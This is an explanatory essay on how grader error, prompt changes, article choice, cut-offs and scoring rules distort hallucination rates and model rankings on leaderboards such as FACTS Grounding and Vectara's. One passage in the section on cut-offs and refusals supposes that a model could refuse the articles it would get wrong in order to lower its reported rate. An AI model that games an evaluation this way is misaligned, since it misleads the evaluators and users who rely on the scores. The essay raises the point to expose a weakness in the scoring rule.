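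Claude's lead may partly reflect which sources it chose. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so GPT may often have cited papers it couldn't read in full. The grader can open PDFs, but it could miss the relevant passage in a long paper and wrongly count a supported claim as a failure. Both problems would make a model that cites research papers look worse than one that cites encyclopedias.

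Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because the model receives the whole conversation each time. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later answers. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation on tasks that required citations but fell on coding tasks, probably because the follow-up coding questions became narrower. A test that stops after one answer would miss both changes.

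## How grader errors distort a reported hallucination rate

A grader's false alarms raise its reported hallucination rate and its misses lower it, but the two rarely cancel exactly. Someone who knows how often a grader makes each error can predict the reported rate, and can sometimes calculate the true rate from it.

### The formula and its inverse

Let *p* be the true share of responses that are ungrounded, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The grader correctly flags a share *s* of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of the grounded ones, so the rate it reports is:

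*q* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose 10 of 100 summaries are ungrounded, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 7 of the 10 ungrounded summaries and 9 of the 90 grounded ones, and reports 16 percent instead of 10. Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1) = (0.16 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which statisticians devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Applied to hallucination, their analysis shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when *p* is below (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*) and too low when *p* is above it. For the example grader, that threshold is 25 percent.

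The inversion fails if *s* + *c* = 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a grader flags grounded and ungrounded responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about groundedness. If *s* + *c* is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected rate. For a grader with a balanced accuracy of 55 percent, *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in *q* moves the corrected rate by ten points.

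The corrected rate can even be negative if *q* is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four language models recommend films and counted the titles missing from a catalogue. The reported rates were between 0.6 and 2.7 percent, and three of the four fell below zero after correction. The published figures suggest this happened because the grader wrongly flagged one of about 40 titles that were in the catalogue, giving an estimated false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, higher than three of the four reported rates. One error in 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 13 percent. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to having only three labelled titles that were really missing.

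### What the FACTS graders would report

The error rates that Jacovi and colleagues published for the first FACTS Grounding graders show how large the distortion can be. The counts below are reconstructed from the rates for each grader's chosen prompt.

| Grader | Ungrounded flagged | Grounded flagged | Reported rate, by response | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 of 62 | 59 of 344 | 24.9% | 42 of 101 (42%) |
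| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 of 62 | 39 of 344 | 18.0% | 34 of 73 (47%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 of 62 | 18 of 344 | 11.1% | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Human labels | | | 15.3% | |

Grading the same responses, GPT-4o would report a hallucination rate more than twice as high as Gemini would. Gemini missed over half of the ungrounded responses, but its rate is closer than GPT-4o's to the human graders' rate because its misses and false alarms partly offset each other. How much they offset each other depends on the true rate. With these error rates, GPT-4o overstates any true rate below about 35 percent, and Gemini overstates any true rate below about 8 percent.

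The correction gives 15.3 percent for every row. This agreement doesn't test the method, because the error rates come from the same responses.

Graders from 2026 can disagree just as much. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, 35.3 percent of which are ungrounded according to the human labels. Three of the graders had almost the same balanced accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, and all figures are percentages.

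| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Reported rate, by response | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5 | 96.8 | 82.7 | 26 | 92 |
| Jev | 79.4 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 37 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 52 | 64 |

Balanced accuracy determines *s* + *c* − 1, and so how much a correction magnifies errors, but not whether the uncorrected rate will be too high or too low. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

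### Why false alarms dominate when true rates are low

As models improve, the grader sees fewer ungrounded responses to catch and more grounded ones to flag by mistake. Perplexity Decider had the fewest false alarms of the three. If its error rates stayed the same, it would report these rates for better and better models:

| True rate, by response | Reported rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
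| 20% | 16.3% | 84% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 70% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 53% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18% |

A model with a true rate of 1 percent hallucinates half as often as one with a true rate of 2 percent, but their reported rates differ by only 0.7 points. Raising the grader's false alarm rate by one point adds almost a full point to the reported rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of the better model's grounded responses instead of 3.2 percent, that model's reported rate would be 4.8 percent and it would rank below the other.

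A gap of a point or two between strong models may therefore come entirely from the grader. Grading more summaries reduces sampling error but leaves the grader's bias unchanged. With 7,700 summaries, roughly the size of Vectara's leaderboard, the sampling error on a reported rate of 5 percent is already down to about half a point either way.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured the effect of grader errors on claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini graded each claim against passages from clinical guidelines. Over three runs with four search methods, the grader flagged 606 claims. The researchers checked all of them, and a doctor confirmed the real errors. Of the 606, 284 (47 percent) contradicted the guidelines, 235 were grader errors, and 87 agreed with some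 other source or with a different version of the guidelines.

The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Based on that review, an estimated 3.2 percent of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. By that estimate, the grader wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of the correct claims, but half its flags were still wrong because correct claims were so much more common than incorrect ones.

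Masimov and colleagues conclude that trusting the grader would overstate the number of detected hallucinations about twofold. This is true of the flags, but the grader also missed errors, so its overall rate was probably slightly too low. The 3.2 percent implies about 450 missed errors, which brings the total to roughly 740 wrong claims, compared with 606 flags. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for missed errors runs from 95 to 963.

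### When errors differ between models

If a grader has the same sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but preserve the models' order. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. The order can change when the grader's error rates differ between models.

Suppose a grader catches 70 percent of ungrounded responses from both of two models but raises more false alarms on Model A's:

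| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, by response | 5% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correct flags, as a share of all responses | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| False alarms, as a share of all responses | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Reported rate | 13.0% | 10.2% |

Model A is more faithful but looks worse. This could easily happen if its responses are longer, since longer responses give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. A grader that scores its own writing more favorably could have a similar effect.

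Correcting both models' hallucination rates with the same grader error rates widens the false gap between them. With an average specificity of 0.925, the corrected rates are 8.8 percent for Model A and 4.3 percent for Model B, so the gap grows from 2.8 to 4.5 points. Recovering the true rates of 5 and 8 percent requires correcting each model's rate with the grader's error rates for that model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though the study measured the accuracy of answers to biology questions rather than groundedness. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95 percent confidence interval, 19 to 49 points). The grader was nearly useless on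 Gemma's answers, with an *s* + *c* − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

### What a correction costs in human labels

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels, and a confidence interval should include that uncertainty. If *n* is the number of responses graded, and *m*ᵤ and *m*ᵍ are the numbers of labelled ungrounded and grounded responses, the variance that Lee and colleagues use for the corrected rate is approximately:

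[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*ᵤ + (1 − *p*)²·*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*ᵍ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Suppose GPT-4o graded one model's responses to all 1,719 FACTS requests and flagged 24.9 percent of them. An interval that ignored grader errors would be narrow, from about 23 to 27 percent, but would exclude the corrected rate of 15.3 percent. With the error rates estimated from the 406 labelled responses, the corrected interval runs from about 7 to 24 percent.

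If those 406 labels were a random sample of the same model's responses, a simple count would give a narrower interval, from about 12 to 19 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using human labels alone is often better. Their analysis implies that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent before the correction can beat a simple count, even at a true rate of 50 percent, and about 96 percent at a true rate of 5 percent. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

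They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which makes the interval narrower. Most evaluations would need more labels to get an interval this narrow.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the grader's rate for all responses and adds the human rate minus the grader's rate on a random labelled sample. For example, if the grader flags 16 percent of all responses, and in the sample it flags 14 percent while humans find 9 percent ungrounded, the estimate is 16 + (9 − 14) = 11 percent. A tuned version, PPI++, starts with the human rate and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's rate for all responses and its rate on the sample. If λ is 0.4, the estimate is 9 + 0.4 × (16 − 14) = 9.8 percent. λ should be smaller for a worse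 grader, so that a useless grader has little effect on the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reply to Lee and colleagues in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, where they prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the inversion in large samples. The table shows that the difference can be considerable. It uses both papers' variance formulas to calculate how many randomly chosen labels each method needs for an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, assuming a true rate of 10 percent, a sensitivity of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and unlimited grader verdicts.

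| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Inverting the formula | about 435 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 180 |
| Counting human labels and ignoring the grader | about 140 |
| PPI++ | about 105 |

Only PPI++ does better than using the human labels alone, and it saves just a quarter of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the grader's scores and human scores. If the true hallucination rate were 2 percent, the same grader would save only about 7 percent of the labels, so graders help least with the models that hallucinate least.

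### Whether one labelled sample can serve many models

With inversion, an evaluator might be able to reuse the same labels across models. Lee and colleagues show that inversion stays unbiased when the labelled responses have a different true hallucination rate from the new ones, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation, so it generally needs fresh labels for each model. For a leaderboard with 50 models, labelling one sample instead of 50 would save a lot of work.

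Fiedler objects that an evaluator can't know whether the error rates are the same for every model without labelling some responses from each, which reduces the work saved by using a shared correction. This objection seems decisive for close comparisons. Even on maths questions, where the grader's error rates for the two models did not clearly differ, a shared correction produced a gap between models that were almost exactly equal. Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and *s* + *c* − 1 for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when *s* + *c* − 1 is low or varies between models.

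Evaluators can also choose more carefully which responses to label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes grouping responses by grader score, labelling some from each group, and weighting the results by group size. The review of accepted cardiology claims used a similar design. A second grader had disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the doctor checked all 11 and a random 89 of the rest. The doctor found that three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the 300 claims gives the 3.2 percent, while the unweighted 5 in 100 would overstate the error rate.

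When a developer only needs to decide whether a model is good enough to use, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the model's score. If the highest acceptable true hallucination rate is 5 percent, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 13 percent of the responses from a model exactly at that limit. A developer who required fewer than 5 percent of responses to be flagged would reject even a model that never hallucinates, because this grader flags 10 percent of fully grounded responses.

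## How changes to the evaluation alter the ranking of models

When scores on a leaderboard are close, a small change in method can move a model many places. Whoever runs the leaderboard chooses the documents, the prompt for the summaries, the grader, the grader's prompt, a cut-off and a scoring rule. A choice that raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but one that affects some models more than others can.

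### Six rankings of nine models

The first version of FACTS Grounding had three graders and two sets of requests, one public and one private, so it produced six rankings of the same nine models. These are the final scores that Jacovi and colleagues report for four of the models, as the percentage of responses that passed:

| Requests | Grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
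|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 79.4 |
| Public | GPT-4o | 71.7 | 70.7 | 66.6 | 60.8 |
| Public | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 70.7 |
| Private | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Private | GPT-4o | 67.8 | 74.9 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| Private | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.0 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 70.1 |

On the private requests, the Claude grader scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4 points above GPT-4o, while the other two graders put GPT-4o ahead by 4.5 and 7 points. The ranking of the same companies' two smaller models changed with the grader in the same way. Graders' preference for models from their own family probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why the Gemini grader, which comes from neither company, scored the OpenAI models higher on the private requests and the Claude models higher on the public ones.

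The choice of requests mattered about as much as the choice of grader. Averaged over the three graders, the Claude models scored 5 and 7 points lower on the private requests than on the public ones, while the two OpenAI models scored about a point higher. Jacovi and colleagues formed the two sets by balanced random sampling, so the sets should be about equally hard. Drops as large as the Claude models' would rarely happen by chance, and the paper doesn't explain them.

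One of the published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be wrong. The eligibility check disqualifies the same responses whichever grader is scoring, and for every other model it lowered the three graders' scores by similar amounts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the private requests, it lowered the scores given by Gemini and GPT-4o by about 6 points, but the score given by Claude by only 1.2. If the mistake is in the final scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall average should be about 81 instead of 79.4, which would move it from fourth place to third.

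Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, 26 are in the same order in all six rankings. In each of the other ten pairs, the two models' average scores are less than 5 points apart. A reader of this leaderboard could reasonably trust a gap of 5 points or more and treat most smaller gaps as unsettled.

Jacovi and colleagues also merged the six rankings with a Condorcet method, which compares models two at a time and places higher the one that is ahead in more of the rankings. They report that the merged order exactly matches the order by average score. But according to the published scores, the top two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are each ahead of the other in three rankings, so only a tie-breaking rule could have separated them.

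### New graders for the same requests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* kept the requests from the first version but used two new graders and a slightly changed grading prompt. The best score was 83.6 in the first version and 74.2, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the second version a year later. Because the grading changed, the lower score does not show that models became less faithful.

The change of graders could by itself account for a drop of 16 percentage points. Of the 320 human-labelled responses used to choose the new graders, the first version's three graders would have passed 86 percent on average, while the two new ones pass 70 percent. By the human labels, 79 percent should have passed.

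The "slight" change to the prompt had very different effects on different graders. These figures, calculated from the published error rates, are the percentages of the same 320 responses that each grader passed:

| Grader | First version's prompt | Second version's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 94 |

GPT-5 became 24 points stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 8 points more lenient. Changing only the wording of the prompt in effect changes the grader, so scores from before and after the change shouldn't be reported in the same table.

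No model appears in the results of both papers, so they can't show whether the stricter graders also changed the order.

The choice of graders also affects the ranking. If the first version had used only its Google and OpenAI graders, as the second version does, GPT-4o would have finished about 2 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 0.6 points below it. In the second version, Google and OpenAI models took the top four places on grounding. The best Claude model scored 7 points below the fourth-placed model, a much larger gap than the self-preference measured in the first version would produce.

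Changing the grader is less likely to alter the ranking when the task is easier to grade. The researchers graded the suite's closed-book knowledge test once with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and once with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and report that the models' ranking stayed the same. Graders have much less room to disagree about whether "Corpus Christi" matches the answer key than about whether a document supports every sentence of a long response.

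### Comparing automated rankings with a human one

With human labels, an evaluator can check an automated ranking of models directly. Tamber and colleagues ranked FaithBench's ten models by the number of summaries in which annotators had marked a hallucination of any kind. They compared this ranking with two automated ones, one from their own method, FaithJudge, and one from Vectara's leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human ranking, and Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

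A random order would have 22.5 inversions on average, and would have 16 or fewer about one time in seven. On this evidence, Vectara's ranking of these ten models was hard to distinguish from a random one.

However, the comparison favours FaithJudge, because it graded summaries of the same articles the annotators had worked on and used their labels as examples. Vectara's ranking came from a much larger set of articles, and FaithBench includes only the disputed ones from that set, so the two leaderboards would probably have differed somewhat even with perfect graders.

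The human ranking can also change. Each model has only 75 summaries, so a hallucination rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Tamber and colleagues show that the order changes depending on whether one counts unwanted, questionable or benign hallucinations. An evaluator concerned only with harmful errors would therefore need a different ranking from one who objects to any addition.

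The two methods agree much better on another set of models. Tamber and colleagues list FaithJudge results for 12 models that also appear in the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Leaving out one tie, the methods rank 8 of the 65 pairs in opposite orders, and both put the same six models in the top half. Vectara's rates are below 2 percent for all of those six and above 3 percent for all of the others. Both methods can evidently separate models that are far apart, and they disagree mostly about models that are close.

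Tamber and colleagues also changed the language model inside FaithJudge. The table gives the number of hallucinated responses out of 511 for each model and grader:

| Model being scored | Graded by o3-mini-high | Graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Graded by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The rate for o3-mini-high ranges from 6 to 18 percent depending on the grader, but Llama 4 Maverick ranks last with all three graders. The other two models change places only when Gemini 2.0 Flash is the grader, and then by two responses. Oddly, each of these two graders puts the other's model first. Three models are too few to show how a whole leaderboard would change, but the pattern matches FACTS Grounding, where the graders disagreed far more about rates than about large differences between models.

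Changing the task can change a model's rank more than changing the grader can. FaithJudge's 511 responses include 150 summaries of news articles and 150 descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied for second of the 12 models on the news summaries, with hallucinations in 12, but came eleventh on the business descriptions, with hallucinations in 37. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last on the news summaries, with 22, and fourth on the business descriptions, with 19. An overall rank that combines the two tasks would mislead anyone who needs a model for only one of them.

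### Vectara's new articles, prompt and detector

Vectara rebuilt its leaderboard in late 2025, by which time many models had clustered at the top of the old one and their hallucination rates were too close to separate them. In the August 2025 edition, the second-place model had a rate of 0.7 percent and GPT-4o, in fifteenth place, had a rate of 1.5 percent, a difference of about seven summaries out of the 831 articles that counted. The confidence interval for GPT-4o's rate runs from about 0.8 to 2.5 percent, which covers the rates of every model from third place to thirty-seventh.

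Vectara changed several things at once:

| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 short ones, mostly news | over 7,700, in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Length | median of about 217 words | up to 32,000 tokens |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Instructions to the model | keep to the passage and give a concise summary | also: don't infer, use at most 20 percent of the original length, and give a set reply if unable to summarise |
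| Articles that count towards the rate | the 831 that every model summarised | those that the model in question summarised |

Vectara classifies about half of the new articles as high complexity, and gives the example of a passage from a technical manual about the pins that control how a chip starts up. Hallucination rates were consistently higher on these articles, and generally higher on longer ones.

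Models did not all get worse by the same amount. The ranks below are positions in the August 2025 list of about 160 models.

| Model | Old rate, by response | Old rank | Rate when the new leaderboard launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 44 | 3.3% (the lowest) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.4% | 13 | over 10% (effort not stated) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | 32 | over 10% |
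| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 93 | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from forty-fourth place to first, although its hallucination rate rose slightly. GPT-5 went from well ahead of it to well behind. The launch ranking included only models that summarised at least 95 percent of the articles, and Vectara dropped some older models that it thought few people still used, so part of any rise in rank comes from the shorter list. But the shorter list can't explain why Flash-Lite overtook GPT-5.

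The longer and harder articles are the most obvious cause, but Vectara's announcement doesn't separate their effect from those of the detector and the prompt. HHEM-2.3 may be better at finding the kind of errors GPT-5 makes. The prompt could also matter because it limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length. For a 217-word article that is 43 words, while most models on the old leaderboard wrote between 60 and 100, so the new limit would have cut many of the old summaries by half. Models that shorten summaries by merging sentences might make more errors than models that leave things out.

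Vectara could separate the effects of the new detector, prompt and articles by changing one at a time. It published the summaries from the old leaderboard, so it could score them again with HHEM-2.3 to isolate the effect of the detector. It could then give a few models the new prompt with the old articles, and attribute any remaining difference to the new articles.

These results are a year old, and newer models have since replaced most of those at the top. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide to the project by the software agency DEV.co, Vectara was still updating the new leaderboard in May 2026, and it covered more than 100 models.

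### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Many of the models that did badly at the launch are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Vectara pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10 percent. These models differ from Flash-Lite in many ways besides reasoning, so their high rates don't by themselves show that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. A fairer test compares versions of one model with more and less reasoning, and the old leaderboard has several such pairs. All figures are hallucination rates by response, in percent.

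| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal and high effort) | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini (low and high effort) | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, first versions | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, updated versions | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5, while the differences for o4-mini, Claude and Gemini are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, did much worse than its model without reasoning, but the gap disappeared when DeepSeek updated both, so the cause was probably how it trained the first R1.

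Other tests also give mixed results. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) gave Claude 4 Opus a faithfulness score of 96 without extended thinking and 92 with it. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 88 without thinking and 84 with it, while GPT-5 scored 100 both in its thinking mode and when it chose how much to think. The highest-ranked models' scores are all multiples of 4, so each 4-point gap may come from a single test item. In the second version of FACTS Grounding, the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 scored 45.6, above o3 (36.2) but below GPT-5 (69.6). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the fewest hallucinations of the 12 models in FaithJudge's ranking.

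Reasoning may still do harm on long documents, which the old leaderboard didn't include. Checking this would require Vectara to publish results on the new articles for the same models at higher and lower reasoning settings.

### Cut-offs and refusals

The cut-off for a detector's scores can decide which of two models ranks higher. In this invented example, each model writes 100 summaries:

| | Model A | Model B |
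|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scores from 0.5 to 0.65 | 3 | 1 |
| Rate with a cut-off of 0.5 | 4% | 5% |
| Rate with a cut-off of 0.65 | 7% | 6% |

Model A has fewer clear failures than the other model but more doubtful summaries, so it ranks higher when the cut-off flags only clear failures and lower when it also flags doubtful summaries. An evaluator can check for this by using the detector's existing scores to calculate the ranking at several cut-offs. If two models change places within a reasonable range of cut-offs, they are too close to rank.

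Scoring rules can also change the ranking. Counting ungrounded responses instead of ungrounded claims can reverse the order of two models, and the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding swapped the top two.

Vectara changed how it treats refusals when it changed its articles. The old leaderboard compared models only on the 831 articles that all of them had summarised, so no model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. The new leaderboard scores each model on whichever articles it summarised. In the most extreme case, a model that would hallucinate in 10 percent of its summaries could refuse 5 percent of the articles, all of them ones it would have got wrong, and report a rate of (10 − 5) / 95, or 5.3 percent. It would still meet the 95 percent requirement for the launch ranking. Real models can't predict their own errors that well, but even a partial ability to do so would move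 a model up several places. The old rule also has a drawback, because one model with an oversensitive content filter can remove an article for every model, and the remaining articles may be unusually easy.

### Running the same test again

Running the same evaluation twice can produce different rankings, because a model may write a different summary and an LLM grader may give a different verdict. Vectara's detector should give the same summary the same score each time, so the variation on its leaderboard comes mainly from the summaries.

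Suppose a model has a probability *p*ᵢ of hallucinating when it summarises article *i*. If it summarises each of *n* articles *k* times, the variance of its overall rate from one test to the next is:

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*k* × *n*²)

If *p*ᵢ is 2 percent for each of 831 articles, a single run will usually give a rate between 1 and 3 percent. On the August 2025 leaderboard, those rates correspond to about sixth place and about fiftieth. Four runs narrow the range to between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, or from about fifteenth place to thirty-seventh.

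If the model instead always fails on the same 2 percent of articles and never on the others, every run gives the same rate, so repeating the test is pointless. Real models are somewhere in between. Vectara ran the old leaderboard's models at a temperature of 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable. This makes the ranking more stable, but each summary is still only one of the summaries the model might write for a user at an ordinary temperature.

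Repeated runs also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of articles. With a fixed budget, adding articles is usually better than repeating runs, because new articles reduce both the error from the choice of articles and the error from variation between runs. Repeats make more sense when articles are scarce or the graders' verdicts vary a lot. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer, which reduces the effect of variation in the grading but not in the answers.

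### What makes a ranking credible

A ranking should identify each model by its dated version, because updates can matter more than differences between companies. On the old Vectara leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3 had a hallucination rate of 3.9 percent, while its March 2025 update had a rate of 8.0 percent and ranked nearly 60 places lower. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, had rates of 1.1 and 2.6 percent. The grader and its prompt should have version numbers too, and a change to either should start a new table.

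**Paired comparisons.** When two models answer the same requests, comparing them request by request is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Let *b* be the share of requests on which only the first model passes and *c* the share on which only the second passes. The gap between them is *b* − *c*, and with *n* requests its standard error is:

√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*]

Suppose two models pass 60 and 57 percent of the 1,719 FACTS requests. If the analysis treats their scores as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points, which leaves it unclear which model is better. A paired analysis compares the models on each request. If the first model passes and the second fails on 9 percent of the requests, and the reverse happens on 6 percent, the interval narrows to 1.2 to 4.8 points, and the first model is clearly ahead according to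 that grader. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others, but it doesn't remove the grader's bias.

Most leaderboards give each model a single rank, which suggests more certainty than the scores justify. A simple alternative is to report a rank interval, found by counting the models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above a model's own and those whose intervals lie entirely below it. In the second version of FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 mini came seventh of 15 with 58.3 percent, plus or minus 2.3. Four models are clearly above it and five clearly below, so its rank could be anything from fifth to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, but the next three models are within a point of one another, and any of them could be second. This method is slightly too cautious, since a paired comparison can separate some models whose intervals overlap.

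Averaging scores over several graders hides their disagreements. Jacovi and colleagues published each grader's scores separately, and these show that the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o depends on the grader. The second version's main results give only the average of its two graders, so readers can't use them to check whether the order of models still depends on the grader.

**Published outputs.** Anyone with the documents, responses and verdicts can try another grader, cut-off or scoring rule, and can check individual verdicts for mistakes. Vectara published the articles and summaries from its old leaderboard but keeps the new articles private, which, according to DEV.co, is meant to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. A model trained on the articles could indeed rise in the ranking without becoming more faithful in general. FACTS Grounding's split into public and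 private halves is a reasonable compromise. A much higher score on the public half is a reason for suspicion, although the unexplained drop in the Claude models' scores shows that such a gap can also have other causes.
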